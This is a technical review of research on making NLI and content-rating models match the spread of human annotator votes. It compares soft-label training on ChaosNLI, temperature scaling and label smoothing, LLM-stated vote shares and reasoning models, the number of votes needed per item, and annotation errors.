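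The result depended on how the researchers obtained the model distribution. In a trial on 300 items, the largest Flan-T5 had a TVD of 0.277 when they read the probabilities of numbered options, and 0.244 when they sampled many replies and counted the labels. For the newer GPT-3, the same change raised the TVD from 0.345 to 0.376.

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, object that such requests are for the model's own answer, with no mention that people might disagree. They told the models to consider disagreement and asked directly what share of annotators would choose a label. Their datasets cover hate speech, emotions in online comments, and preferences between chatbot replies.

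The stated shares matched the human shares more closely than the shares among ten sampled replies did in 92.5% of comparisons on randomly chosen items, and in 98.3% on items that divided people. This comparison favours stated shares because the request for sampled replies asked for the most likely human label, so a model that followed it perfectly would give the majority's answer all ten times. Sampling was better at predicting the majority label.

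#### Whether reasoning helps

Ni and colleagues also tested whether models predict disagreement better if they write out their reasoning first. They compared models from the DeepSeek-R1 series with ordinary instruction-tuned models built on the same base models, at sizes from 8 to 671 billion parameters. The DeepSeek-R1 models learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming.

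The table covers items on which between a third and a half of annotators were in the minority. It shows the average difference between the predicted and actual shares, which equals the TVD when there are two labels. Each figure is the mean of the study's averages for five datasets.

| | No examples in the request | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, immediate answer | 0.260 | 0.243 |
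| Ordinary model, reasoning first | 0.211 | 0.238 |
| R1 reasoning model | 0.246 | 0.264 |

The researchers conclude that R1-style reasoning harms predictions of disagreement, while reasoning by ordinary models helps. Reasoning did help ordinary models in both columns, though the benefit almost disappeared with examples. Whether R1-style reasoning does harm depends on the comparison. Without examples, the R1 models did worse than ordinary models that reasoned, but better than ordinary models that answered immediately. The R1 models' training on problems with a single correct answer is therefore a more likely cause of harm than the reasoning itself.

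A reading of 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and its ordinary counterpart disagreed supports this explanation. In 85% of them, R1's reasoning relied on the assumption that all annotators would apply the guidelines in the same objective way, while the ordinary model's reasoning took account of people with different backgrounds. Forcing the R1 models to reason for longer rarely made a significant difference.

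None of the averages in the table is good, since a program that always predicted an even split could never be wrong by more than 0.17 on these items. That program would do badly on items where people agree. On randomly chosen items, which include both those where people agree and those where they don't, a small DeBERTa network trained on thousands of human vote shares came closer to people than the best language model on four of the five datasets.

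*Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) compares the same models before and after reasoning. It tests seven open reasoning models on the three datasets in ChaosNLI, using the probability each model gives to each answer option. After reasoning, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between these probabilities and the human votes was lower in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset, usually by a modest amount. For Qwen3-30B on MNLI, for example, it fell from 0.093 to 0.080, even though the model chose the majority label less often. The comparison may overstate the benefit of reasoning, since these models learned to reason before every answer and may do unusually badly without it.

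In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues gave each model reasoning written by another model. On MNLI, the text explained about 99% of the variation in accuracy, so different models mostly chose the same label after reading the same reasoning. But the model giving the answer explained 83% of the variation in divergence. The reasoning usually ended with an explicit conclusion, which determines the top label but contains little information about how many people would choose the others.

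The two studies are reasonably consistent. Reasoning before answering tends to bring a given model's predictions slightly closer to the votes, but models whose training rewarded one correct answer match the votes less well to begin with when people disagree.

#### Predictions for individual annotators and panels of models

Leonardelli and colleagues organised the 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition. The two teams that predicted individual annotators' labels and then pooled the predictions both used large language models. Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, trained a language model first on more than 40 datasets with many disagreements, then on each competition dataset. To predict a person's label, they included as many of that person's earlier labels as would fit in the prompt. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, used ten labels per person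 without further training and found the pooled predictions competitive.

Smaller trained networks also did well. A team using XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, ranked first at predicting the vote distribution on the irony dataset. Another team found that averaging several answers from a language model reliably improved its predictions. Selecting the best of several answers, a method that works in mathematics, did not transfer to this task, probably because no single answer is best when the target is a spread of opinions.

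Averaging across different models has limits too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) collects one vote from each of nine language models on 1,000 ChaosNLI items and compares the nine votes with the 100 human ones. It reports an average TVD of 0.192 on the third of items with the most agreement and 0.345 on the third with the least. Part of that rise is sampling noise, since nine randomly chosen people would have a TVD of about 0.08 on an item where human votes split 90/10 and about 0.17 on one where they split 60/30/10. The models' TVDs are well above both figures, which fits the study's explanation that the models tend to make the same choice.

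*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (September 2026) reports similar results for a single language model that predicts the whole distribution of votes. Its predictions for ChaosNLI differed from the human votes by three times as much as sampling noise would explain. The model's self-reported confidence averaged above 90 out of 100 and did not indicate where it was wrong. Each prediction was still about as informative as five human votes, so it could be useful where nobody has collected any.

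*Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) compares people's and models' ratings of how likely inferences are. Pooling all the models' ratings brought them closer to people's ratings, but people's ratings were still closer to each other. One model, Gemini 3, wrote longer reasoning for items where people's ratings varied more (correlation 0.50), so its reasoning contained some information about human disagreement that its ratings did not fully reflect.

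### Ten votes on a thousand items

Training on human vote shares became widely known through image classification, where Peterson and colleagues used about 50 votes per photograph in 2019. An earlier paper on NLI, *Soft Label Memorization-Generalization for Natural Language Inference* (2017), reports that replacing less than 0.1% of the training data with items labeled with crowd vote distributions could improve three networks' accuracy. It does not focus on whether the networks' probabilities match the crowd's.

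Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021), in *Capturing Label Distribution*, measured both and kept the number of human labels constant. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on several hundred thousand items with one label each. For the comparison, they replaced 10,000 of these items with 1,000 ChaosNLI items, using ten of the 100 votes available for each. They trained the network on the single labels first and then on the vote shares, because mixing the two brought no improvement.

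The researchers also tried three ways to make the original model less confident without any votes on the training items: temperature scaling, label smoothing and prediction smoothing. Prediction smoothing takes a fixed share of probability from the trained model's top label and divides it equally among all three labels. For each method, they chose the setting that made the average entropy of the predictions match that of the human votes.

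The table shows the results on 500 held-out ChaosNLI items from each source. Accuracy is how often the model's answer matches the majority of the 100 votes.

| | SNLI: KL | SNLI: accuracy | MNLI: KL | MNLI: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single labels only | 0.548 | 0.710 | 0.799 | 0.604 |
| Label smoothing | 0.338 | 0.710 | 0.372 | 0.602 |
| Prediction smoothing | 0.326 | 0.710 | 0.347 | 0.604 |
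| Temperature scaling | 0.281 | 0.710 | 0.324 | 0.604 |
| 1,000 items with ten votes | 0.203 | 0.740 | 0.179 | 0.690 |

Training on several votes per item gave the lowest KL divergence and was the only method that improved accuracy. The accuracy gain was 15 of 500 items on SNLI and 43 on MNLI.

Assigning each label a probability of one third would give a KL divergence of about 0.54 on SNLI and 0.37 on MNLI. The original model did no better than this on SNLI and much worse on MNLI. Most of the improvement from training on the ten-vote items came from removing the model's overconfidence, since temperature scaling alone achieved about 77% of the same reduction in KL divergence on both datasets.

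The recalibrated models could probably have done better still, because matching the average human entropy does not minimise the KL divergence. Zhang and colleagues found that smoothing the SNLI predictions beyond that point reduced the divergence further. Adding prediction smoothing to the model trained on ten votes improved results slightly on SNLI but worsened them slightly on MNLI.

#### Clear items and divided items

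The methods differ more clearly in how they distribute uncertainty over items. Zhang and colleagues plotted histograms of entropy for the SNLI items. The human votes ranged from near agreement to an almost even split, while the original model's predictions clustered near zero entropy. Smoothing raised the entropy of all the predictions, so the model was not confident on any item. Only training on several votes produced a histogram like the human one, with low entropy on some items and high entropy on others.

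Confident predictions are missing because prediction smoothing limits the top label's probability. On SNLI, smoothing moved 12.5% of the probability, so the top label could never have more than 91.7%, and the entropy could never be below 0.34 nats, even if all 100 people agreed. Temperature scaling sets no minimum entropy, but it also treats every item alike.

A histogram of entropies does not show whether the model is uncertain about the right items, since two histograms can match even when different items have the high entropies. The lower KL divergence and the study's examples suggest that the model is uncertain about at least some of the right items. In one example, the description is of six men with number plaques taking part in an outdoor race, and the statement is that a group of marathoners run.

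| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 31% | 68% | 1% |
| Single labels only | 1% | 97% | 2% |
| Same model, temperature 1.75 | 6% | 85% | 9% |
| Trained on ten votes per item | 27% | 65% | 8% |

The third row shows the rounded probabilities from the second row after scaling with the study's temperature for SNLI. Scaling moves some probability to both minor labels but keeps contradiction ahead of entailment, although almost nobody chose contradiction. The model trained on ten votes gives most of the extra probability to entailment. The researchers selected examples where training had helped, so this one illustrates what the method can do but doesn't show how often it succeeds.

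Averages over all the SNLI test items show the same pattern. People seldom split between entailment and contradiction, and the less popular of these two labels got only 3% of the votes on average. The original model gave that label a probability of 2%. Smoothing raised the probability to 6%, and training on ten votes raised it to 4%.

#### Smaller budgets and a missing control

The results were much the same with a budget of 150,000 labels. With a budget of 15,000, replacing 10,000 single-label items left only 5,000, and the benefits were less clear. On SNLI, accuracy against the original labels fell from 0.668 to 0.624, but accuracy against the 100-vote majority rose from 0.656 to 0.674. The average entropy of the predictions reached 0.985 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three labels, so the model was uncertain about almost every example. Its KL divergence still improved, from 0.534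 to 0.336, but its Jensen-Shannon distance worsened from 0.264 to 0.293. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model had seen too few different examples.

The main experiment is also harder to interpret because the 1,000 extra items came from ChaosNLI, like the test items, while the items they replaced came from ordinary training data. The new items therefore had more votes, were more disputed, and were labelled by the same group of annotators as the test items. Any of these differences could have improved the match.

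The choice of annotators seems to have mattered. On MNLI, accuracy against the new majority labels rose from 0.604 to 0.690, but accuracy against the original labels fell from 0.670 to 0.646. The model may partly have learned how ChaosNLI's annotators use the three labels. The researchers could have isolated the effect of several votes by training another model on ChaosNLI items with one vote each.

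### The majority label or five votes on the same items

Meissner, Thumwanit and colleagues (2021), in *Embracing Ambiguity*, ran a comparison without this weakness. They used about 36,000 SNLI and MNLI items that already had five labels each, leaving out any that were in ChaosNLI. After training BERT on single labels, they trained it further on these items, with either the majority label or each label's share of the five votes as the target. The table gives the Jensen-Shannon distance between the model's predictions and the 100 votes on each ChaosNLI item, and the model's accuracy against the majority vote.

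| | SNLI: distance | SNLI: accuracy | MNLI: distance | MNLI: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 0.238 | 0.750 | 0.335 | 0.557 |
| Majority labels | 0.231 | 0.750 | 0.302 | 0.566 |
| Five-vote shares | 0.189 | 0.755 | 0.262 | 0.581 |

The study reports reductions in distance of 20.5% and 21.7% compared with the model before further training. Compared with the model trained on the majority labels of the same items, the reductions are 18% and 13%. On MNLI, further training with majority labels produced almost half of the total improvement, and the vote shares produced the rest.

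This is good evidence that vote shares help, even with only five votes, because the items and the amount of training were the same. The evidence for higher accuracy is weaker, since the gain is about 8 items out of 1,514 on SNLI and 24 out of 1,599 on MNLI. In a separate test, the researchers ran three rounds of training on two thirds of the MNLI items in ChaosNLI and testing on the remaining third. Average accuracy rose from 50.1% to 52.1%, but nearly all of the gain came from one round, and accuracy fell in another.

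Meissner and colleagues also found that the distance stayed about the same whether or not people mostly agreed on an item. They take this as a sign that the model recognises ambiguous items. The distance could also stay about the same if the model were too uncertain about the clear items and too confident about the divided ones. When they read individual predictions, they found a drift towards neutral, which made some correct answers wrong. Neutral is the usual second choice when people disagree, so a model could get closer to the votes by favouring it on every item.

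#### One person's uncertainty is not a distribution over people

The researchers then added about 55,000 SNLI items from another dataset, UNLI, in which one person had rated each statement's likelihood from 0 to 1. They converted the ratings into distributions with a simple formula. For example, a rating of 0.7 became 40% entailment and 60% neutral.

Training on the UNLI items mostly made the results worse. After further training on these items alone, the distance between the model's predictions and the human votes on SNLI was 0.283, larger than without that training, and accuracy fell from 0.750 to 0.596. Many UNLI ratings were close to 0 or 1, and removing the most extreme ones recovered much of the loss.

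The conversion is also flawed because the shares of labels that people would choose can't be calculated from one person's degree of belief. A rating of 0.7 describes how likely one person finds a statement. If everybody gave that rating, they might all choose neutral when they had to pick a label, and the correct target would then be 100% neutral.

Meissner and colleagues accept that, for the same total number of labels, more items with one label each would probably give higher accuracy than fewer items with five. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite at their larger labelling budgets, but their ten-vote items had an advantage because they came from the same source as the test items.

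### Corrected majority labels and vote shares

Collecting more votes replaces a single label with a distribution, and it sometimes shows that the old label was not the majority's choice. In ChaosNLI, the majority label changed on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. A model that improves after training on new votes may have benefited mainly from these corrections.

Pavlovic and colleagues separated the two effects in 2026 experiments with images of digits. They recruited 480 annotators, who answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits on every image. Some images were ordinary handwriting, and others were synthetic blends of two digits, labelled by an existing model. The human majority differed from the original label on about 3% of the handwritten digits and 33% of the synthetic ones.

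The researchers trained networks on the original labels, on the new majority labels, and on the new vote shares. Going from original to majority labels shows the effect of correcting labels, and going from majority labels to vote shares shows the effect of softening them. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for LeNet, the most capable of the three networks.

| | Original to new majority label | New majority label to vote shares |
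|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, annotators unanimous | −0.4 | +1.6 |
| Handwritten, annotators divided | −0.2 | +2.9 |
| Synthetic, annotators unanimous | +14.8 | +4.0 |
| Synthetic, annotators divided | +4.4 | +4.4 |

Correcting the original labels did not help where they were reliable, and the whole gain came from the vote shares, but the corrections contributed at least as much as the vote shares where many labels were wrong. Comparing only the original labels with the vote shares would have made all 18.8 points gained on the unanimous synthetic images look like an effect of soft labels.

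On divided synthetic images, the KL divergence from the human votes also fell, from 1.61 with the model-made labels to 0.91 with the human majority and 0.48 with the vote shares. Replacing the model-made labels with the human majority therefore accounts for about 62% of the reduction. On divided handwritten digits, it accounts for about 36%.

The labels from the existing model were a poor substitute for human votes. For one network, the correlation between its confidence on a synthetic image and the share of annotators who were unsure about it was −0.72 after training on the vote shares, −0.38 after training on the human majority, and −0.10 after training on the existing model's labels. This result applies to one way of generating labels, and newer models might imitate people better. The networks and images were deliberately simple, and the researchers caution against assuming the same results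 for language.

For NLI, Singh and colleagues' ChaosNLI comparison is the closest equivalent to the second step. They took majority labels and vote shares from the same 100 votes, so corrected labels cannot explain the 13% reduction in KL divergence. Training on Zhang and colleagues' ten-vote items reduced KL divergence by 63% on SNLI and 78% on MNLI. The two experiments used different networks, but Singh and colleagues' model trained on majority labels was already much closer to the votes than Zhang and colleagues' original RoBERTa. This suggests that much of the larger reduction came from correcting an unusually overconfident model, or simply from training on ChaosNLI items.

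## How many labels are needed, and whether recalibration does as well

If 60% of people would give a certain answer, the share observed among $n$ people has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{n}}$$

If 60% of people would give an answer, the standard error of the share estimated from labels is about 0.22 with 5 labels, 0.12 with 16 and 0.05 with 100. Exactly three out of five randomly chosen people will give that answer only about 35% of the time, so five labels describe a single item poorly.

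A model in training can combine information from many items, though. Over 1,000 similar items with five labels each, the standard error of the average share is below 0.01. The number of labels needed per item therefore depends on how much the model learns from one item about another, which has to be tested by experiment. In next-word prediction, GPT-2's gains on Provo levelled off at around 16 answers per context.

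### From 3 to 100 votes per item

Kohli (2026) ran this experiment for NLI in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*. The study used the 3,113 SNLI and MNLI items in ChaosNLI, with 2,179 for training and 467 for testing. Kohli took a DeBERTa network already trained for NLI on single labels and fine-tuned it on the vote shares among 3 to 100 randomly chosen votes per item.

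The table gives the KL divergence from the 100 votes and the entropy correlation, which is high if the model is more uncertain on the items people disagree about. The percentages are the share of the total improvement over majority labels that was achieved with each number of votes.

| Votes per item | KL divergence | Entropy correlation | Improvement in KL | Improvement in correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
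| Majority label | 0.232 | 0.482 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.154 | 0.569 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 0.149 | 0.588 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 0.144 | 0.608 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 0.140 | 0.633 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 0.137 | 0.648 | 98% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.135 | 0.652 | 100% | 100% |

KL divergence flattens at about 10 votes, and the entropy correlation at somewhere between 20 and 50. Kohli's explanation is that KL divergence depends mostly on the share of the most popular label, which a few votes estimate fairly well, while entropy also depends on the shares of the rarer labels. With three votes, an item's entropy can only be 0 bits (a 3–0 vote), 0.92 bits (2–1) or 1.58 bits (1–1–1). The entropy of three votes correlated at only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100, compared with 0.74 for ten votes.

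The pattern also appeared with a larger RoBERTa network and on DICES-990, a set of 990 conversations that at least 58 people each rated as safe or unsafe. On DICES-990, three votes per conversation gave 90% of the improvement in KL divergence and 62% of the improvement in entropy correlation. The exact thresholds are less certain, because across five training runs on ChaosNLI, the entropy correlation passed 90% of its improvement at 20 votes in two runs and at 50 in the other three.

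The experiment probably makes the first few votes look more valuable than they are, because its baseline is trained on the majority label rather than on one randomly chosen vote per item. A random vote would have given the right target on average. So we can't tell how much of the 81% comes from having three votes and how much from no longer training on the majority label.

The experiment also used more votes than the table shows. Kohli used all 100 votes on each of another 467 items to decide when to stop training. That is 46,700 votes, more than the 43,580 needed to give every training item 20 votes.

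A small correction to the vote counts can replace many extra votes. Kohli added a third of a vote to each label before computing the shares, so ten votes split 6/4/0 gave shares of 58/39/3 percent instead of 60/40/0. In one set of runs, this lowered the KL divergence with ten votes from 0.150 to 0.137, close to the 0.136 with 100 votes. The entropy correlation rose from 0.594 to 0.617, still below the 0.640 with 100 votes.

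### Label smoothing as a control

Training on vote shares seems to do more than make a model less confident, since label smoothing also lowers confidence but doesn't work as well. Kohli tried five strengths of smoothing. The best reduced the KL divergence from 0.226 to 0.175, more than half of the way to the 0.136 reached with vote shares. But the entropy correlation stayed between 0.446 and 0.489 at every strength, compared with 0.487 for majority labels and 0.643 for vote shares.

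The next table shows the KL divergence for three groups of test items, sorted by how much people disagreed.

| Training target | Least disagreement | Middle third | Most disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.299 |
| Label smoothing, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| Label smoothing, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.143 |
| Vote shares | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.167 |

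Strong smoothing did better than the vote shares on the most disputed items, but its KL divergence was more than twice as high on the clearest ones. On a dataset of only disputed items, strong smoothing would have looked like the better method.

Temperature scaling did not close the gap either. The best smoothed model then had a KL divergence of 0.161 and an entropy correlation of 0.494, compared with 0.127 and 0.654 for the model trained on vote shares. Kohli fitted the majority-label model's temperature to majority labels, so the experiment did not fairly test whether temperature scaling could improve that model.

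### The case for recalibration without extra labels

*Capture Human Disagreement Distributions by Calibrated Networks for Natural Language Inference* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) argues that a model calibrated to accuracy already reflects human disagreement, which would make collecting several labels per item unnecessary. The paper repeats an experiment by Meissner and colleagues, who trained BERT further on about 36,000 items with five labels each. It then adds label smoothing and temperature scaling to the comparison. The table gives the Jensen-Shannon distance between each model's predictions and the 100 votes per item in ChaosNLI.

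| | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 0.244 | 0.343 |
| Further training on majority labels | 0.261 | 0.348 |
| Further training on smoothed majority labels | 0.233 | 0.255 |
| Further training on five-vote shares | 0.192 | 0.276 |
| Temperature chosen on other items (1.2 and 1.5) | 0.227 | 0.290 |
| Temperature chosen on the test items (2.0 and 4.0) | 0.200 | 0.233 |

Temperature scaling did worse than training on five-vote shares on both datasets when the researchers chose the temperatures on items outside the test set. It did better on MNLI only when they chose the temperature on the test items, which they acknowledge is not valid. They also used the model's accuracy on ChaosNLI to set the strength of smoothing. Smoothing did better than training on vote shares on MNLI, even at a weaker setting, but clearly worse on SNLI.

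The MNLI result probably arose because people mostly agree on the items used for further training, while Nie and colleagues selected the ChaosNLI items for disagreement. The model trained on five-vote shares was therefore still overconfident on the MNLI test items, with average confidence of 79% and accuracy of 58%. Temperature scaling would probably have helped this model too, but Wang and colleagues did not try it on ChaosNLI.

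Wang and colleagues' results on more ordinary items also contradict their argument. On MNLI items with five labels, a temperature of 1.5 reduced ECE from 0.055 to 0.014 but increased the distance to the votes from 0.190 to 0.220. They attribute the increase to the noise in five votes. A simpler explanation is that a higher temperature lowers the model's confidence on the many items where everybody agrees. *Distributed NLI* (2021) also found that recalibrated models tend to predict more disagreement than people show.

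Tao and colleagues propose a way to choose a temperature without individual votes. They take the average probability the model gives to labels other than the majority label, use it as the strength of label smoothing, and fit the temperature to the smoothed labels. For RoBERTa-Large on ChaosNLI, this lowered the true-label ECE from 10.6% to 4.2%, close to the 3.2% they got by fitting to the vote shares. The method assumes that this average probability is close to the level of human disagreement. This was roughly true here, but not for one of their medical image classifiers, where the method hardly helped.

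They also tried computing a separate temperature for each item from the model's scores. This could in principle treat disputed and clear items differently, but with majority labels as the target it did no better than a single temperature.

### A correction with twelve parameters

The strongest evidence for recalibration comes from a study of cyberbullying. Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, used 9,553 Instagram comments that five crowd workers had rated as mild, moderate or severe. All five workers agreed on only 4.1% of the comments. The researchers trained one DeBERTa model on the majority labels and an otherwise identical one on the vote shares. They then corrected each model's probabilities $p$ with a fitted map:

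$$q = \mathrm{softmax}(W \log p + b)$$

$W$ is a 3×3 matrix and $b$ is a vector of three numbers, so the map has twelve parameters, which are the same for every comment. The table shows the distance to the vote shares on comments from threads that were not used to train the model or fit the map.

| | TVD | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.318 | 0.294 |
| … with a temperature fitted to majority labels | 0.263 | 0.182 |
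| … with a map fitted to majority labels | 0.237 | 0.164 |
| … with a map fitted to vote shares | 0.233 | 0.144 |
| Trained on vote shares | 0.233 | 0.155 |
| … with a map fitted to vote shares | 0.228 | 0.137 |

The model trained on majority labels came closer to the votes with the map than the model trained on vote shares did without one. When both had a map, training on vote shares reduced the squared distance by another 0.007, a small difference that appeared in all five repetitions of the training.

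The map needs information about the votes, because fitting it to majority labels gave a worse result. But a single vote per comment was enough, and gave a squared distance of 0.146. One vote per item was also enough for Tao and colleagues' temperature scaling.

Bisharat and colleagues estimate that sampling noise keeps the squared distance from falling below 0.069. This estimate is probably too low, because they calculated it from the observed shares of only five votes. The standard correction raises it to about 0.086. The best model's distance is well above both figures.

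#### What the map can and cannot repair

The map can make all predictions less confident, as temperature scaling does. It can also raise the probability of a level the model generally underrates, or move probability between two levels the model tends to confuse. But its only input is the model's three probabilities. Suppose all five workers called one comment mild, while three called another mild and two called it moderate. If the model gives both comments 80/18/2, the map will give them the same new probabilities, whatever its parameters.

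In this dataset, that limitation hardly affects the average distance. Bisharat and colleagues also tested a lookup table with only three possible outputs, which were the average vote shares for comments that the model labels mild, moderate or severe. Its squared distance was 0.154, about the same as for the uncorrected model trained on vote shares. The map reduced the distance from 0.342 to 0.149 for Qwen3.6-27B, a large language model that had been given none of the ratings. An average distance near 0.15 is therefore not evidence that a model can identify which comments divide people.

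Other results suggest that these models mostly can't predict which comments people disagree about more. For the model trained on vote shares, the correlation between the entropy of the predictions and that of the votes was about 0.12, and the map raised it only to 0.14. A model trained on majority labels did equally well on a similar measure. The models' squared distances were much larger on unanimous comments (0.32 to 0.34) than on comments with a 3–2 split (0.06 to 0.07). Because 96% of the comments have some disagreement, a model can do well on average by predicting moderate disagreement for all of them.

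The researchers repeated the comparison on EPIC, a dataset about irony, and ConvAbuse, which rates abuse of chatbots on five levels. Temperature scaling closed 63% of the gap between the original model and the estimated minimum on EPIC, but only 27% on ConvAbuse. The map gave no further improvement on either dataset, and training on vote shares added about five percentage points on each. Recalibration therefore accounted for most of the improvement on both datasets, although the improvement on ConvAbuse was small with every method.

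Whether a model needs to identify divisive items depends on its use. Bisharat and colleagues simulated a system that sends 30% of comments to human moderators and decides the rest itself. It agreed with the majority on 77% of the remaining comments when it sent the ones the model was least confident about, and on 75% when it sent the ones people disagreed about most. Even perfect knowledge of the disagreement would not have helped the system choose which comments to send. Knowing the disagreement would matter to a moderator who wants to know whether a particular comment is contested.

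### Why the studies reach different conclusions

Much of the conflict comes from the choice of measure. When the measure is average distance, the studies broadly show that making an overconfident model less confident achieves a large part of the improvement that training on votes does. Temperature scaling gave about three quarters of that improvement in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, and the twelve-parameter map gave 96% in the cyberbullying study. Kohli's smoothed models also improved considerably on this measure, but they failed on the entropy correlation, which Wang and colleagues did not report.

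The measure does not explain everything, because training on vote shares raised the entropy correlation in Kohli's experiment but apparently not in the cyberbullying study. The number of votes used for training probably doesn't explain this difference. Kohli's model reached a correlation of 0.588 with five votes on each of about 2,200 training items, while the cyberbullying model had up to five votes on each of about 8,600 comments.

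Testing against only five votes lowers the correlation, because the entropy of five votes is a noisy measure of disagreement. In ChaosNLI, the entropy of three votes correlates with that of 100 votes at 0.44, and the entropy of ten votes does so at 0.74, so the value for five votes should be somewhere between. Kohli's model would then score roughly 0.26 to 0.44 against five votes, still well above 0.12.

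The remaining difference could come from the task. Workers may disagree about severity because they use the scale differently, which a model can't predict from the comment. But safety ratings are also subjective, and training on votes raised the entropy correlation on DICES-990 from 0.44 to 0.77. The training procedure could also matter, because Kohli kept the version of each model that did best on separate validation items, while Bisharat and colleagues trained every model for eight epochs. A model that keeps training on vote shares from only five votes may start to learn the sampling error in those shares. That would also explain why the map still improved the model trained on vote shares. Neither study tests these explanations.

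### More items or more votes per item

Kohli's curve shows the value of extra votes on a fixed set of items. A researcher with a fixed budget has to compare this with the value of new items. Under Amin and colleagues' formula for the best number of responses per prompt, extra votes on an item are worth buying only if a new item costs something beyond its votes. Otherwise, it is best to collect one vote each on as many items as possible.

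In practice, new items often cost something; people had to write the statements for SNLI, for example. The formula also leaves out the overconfidence that can come from training on the same single label in every epoch. Collecting several votes per item reduces this overconfidence.

The experimental evidence is thin. Zhang and colleagues' budget experiment favoured ten votes per item, but the ten-vote items came from the same source as the test items. In their further test, which kept the total number of votes the same, collecting 5, 10 or 20 per item made no difference to the results.

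In Kohli's results, going from 10 to 100 votes on every training item takes about 196,000 more votes and lowers the KL divergence by only 0.009. The same number of votes would be enough to label nearly 20,000 new items with ten votes each. That would probably help more, but nobody has tested it on ChaosNLI.

For testing, by contrast, a smaller set of items with many votes each is more useful, because the purpose is to compare the model with people on each item. This is especially true when measuring whether the model is uncertain about the same items that people disagree on.

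### Errors and real differences

More votes reduce sampling noise, but they don't remove mistakes. Suppose there are three labels and 10% of all votes are random clicks. An item on which everyone agrees will then have shares of about 93/3/3, and collecting 1,000 votes will only measure those shares more precisely. Random clicks have the same effect on the training target as label smoothing with $\alpha = 0.1$, so a model trained on these votes learns to be slightly uncertain about every item.

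To separate mistakes from real disagreement, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (*VariErr NLI*, 2024) had four trained annotators label 500 MNLI items from ChaosNLI and explain each label in a sentence. At least a month later, the same annotators judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense for its label, without being told who wrote it. A label counts as an error if nobody who gave it still accepted their own explanation.

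In one item, the text says that newspaper preprints, a kind of advertising insert, might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the statement to be judged is that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral, because the text gives no upper limit, and both stood by their answer. One chose entailment and later withdrew it. Another chose contradiction, because the text "says 5 or 6 cents, not $5", and also withdrew it. The study's definition makes the contradiction label an error, but it would have been valid under a majority vote of the other annotators, since two of the three found the explanation acceptable.

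The annotators gave 878 different labels to the 500 items, and 129 of these (15%) were errors. The study also reports that 188 items (38%) were "self-identified as errors". That figure must count items with at least one withdrawn explanation, since 129 wrong labels can't affect more than 129 items. Removing the errors lowered the average number of labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50, so about a third of the apparent disagreement was error. The rest remained after the annotators had reconsidered.

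Annotators withdrew 25% of the contradiction labels and 20% of the entailment labels but only 6% of the neutral ones, so these errors were not spread evenly, as random clicks would be. If ordinary crowd votes contain similar errors, a model trained on them will give too little probability to neutral. Annotators may have withdrawn fewer neutral labels partly because neutral is easy to defend, since they can nearly always say that the text leaves a question open. They may also have changed their minds because another explanation persuaded them, in which case their first answer was a real opinion and not a slip. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) applies a statistical model of measurement error to the same data, whose two rounds make it possible to estimate how difficult each item is and how annotators consistently differ.

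Cleaning a dataset by dropping labels that few people chose would remove more real opinions than errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues used several methods to rank the 878 labels by how suspicious they were, and counted the errors among the top 100.

| Ranking method | Errors among the top 100 |
|---|---|
| Random order | 15 |
| How the label's probability changed during training | 23–24 |
| Fewest of the 100 ChaosNLI votes | 35 |
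| Fewest of the four annotators | 42 |
| GPT-4's judgement of the explanations | 46 |
| Fewest approvals from the other annotators | 47 |

Of the 100 labels with the fewest ChaosNLI votes, 65 were valid, and nearly all 65 belonged to items with more than one valid label. GPT-4 did about as well as the other annotators on this measure, but it had their written explanations, which ordinary datasets don't include. Newer models may do better. Weber-Genzel and colleagues did not test whether a model trained on the cleaned labels matches people more closely.

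Even accurate cleaning isn't always desirable. A researcher who wants to predict how 100 crowd workers will vote should keep the errors, because the next 100 workers will make similar ones. Removing the errors is better for predicting what people think after some reflection.
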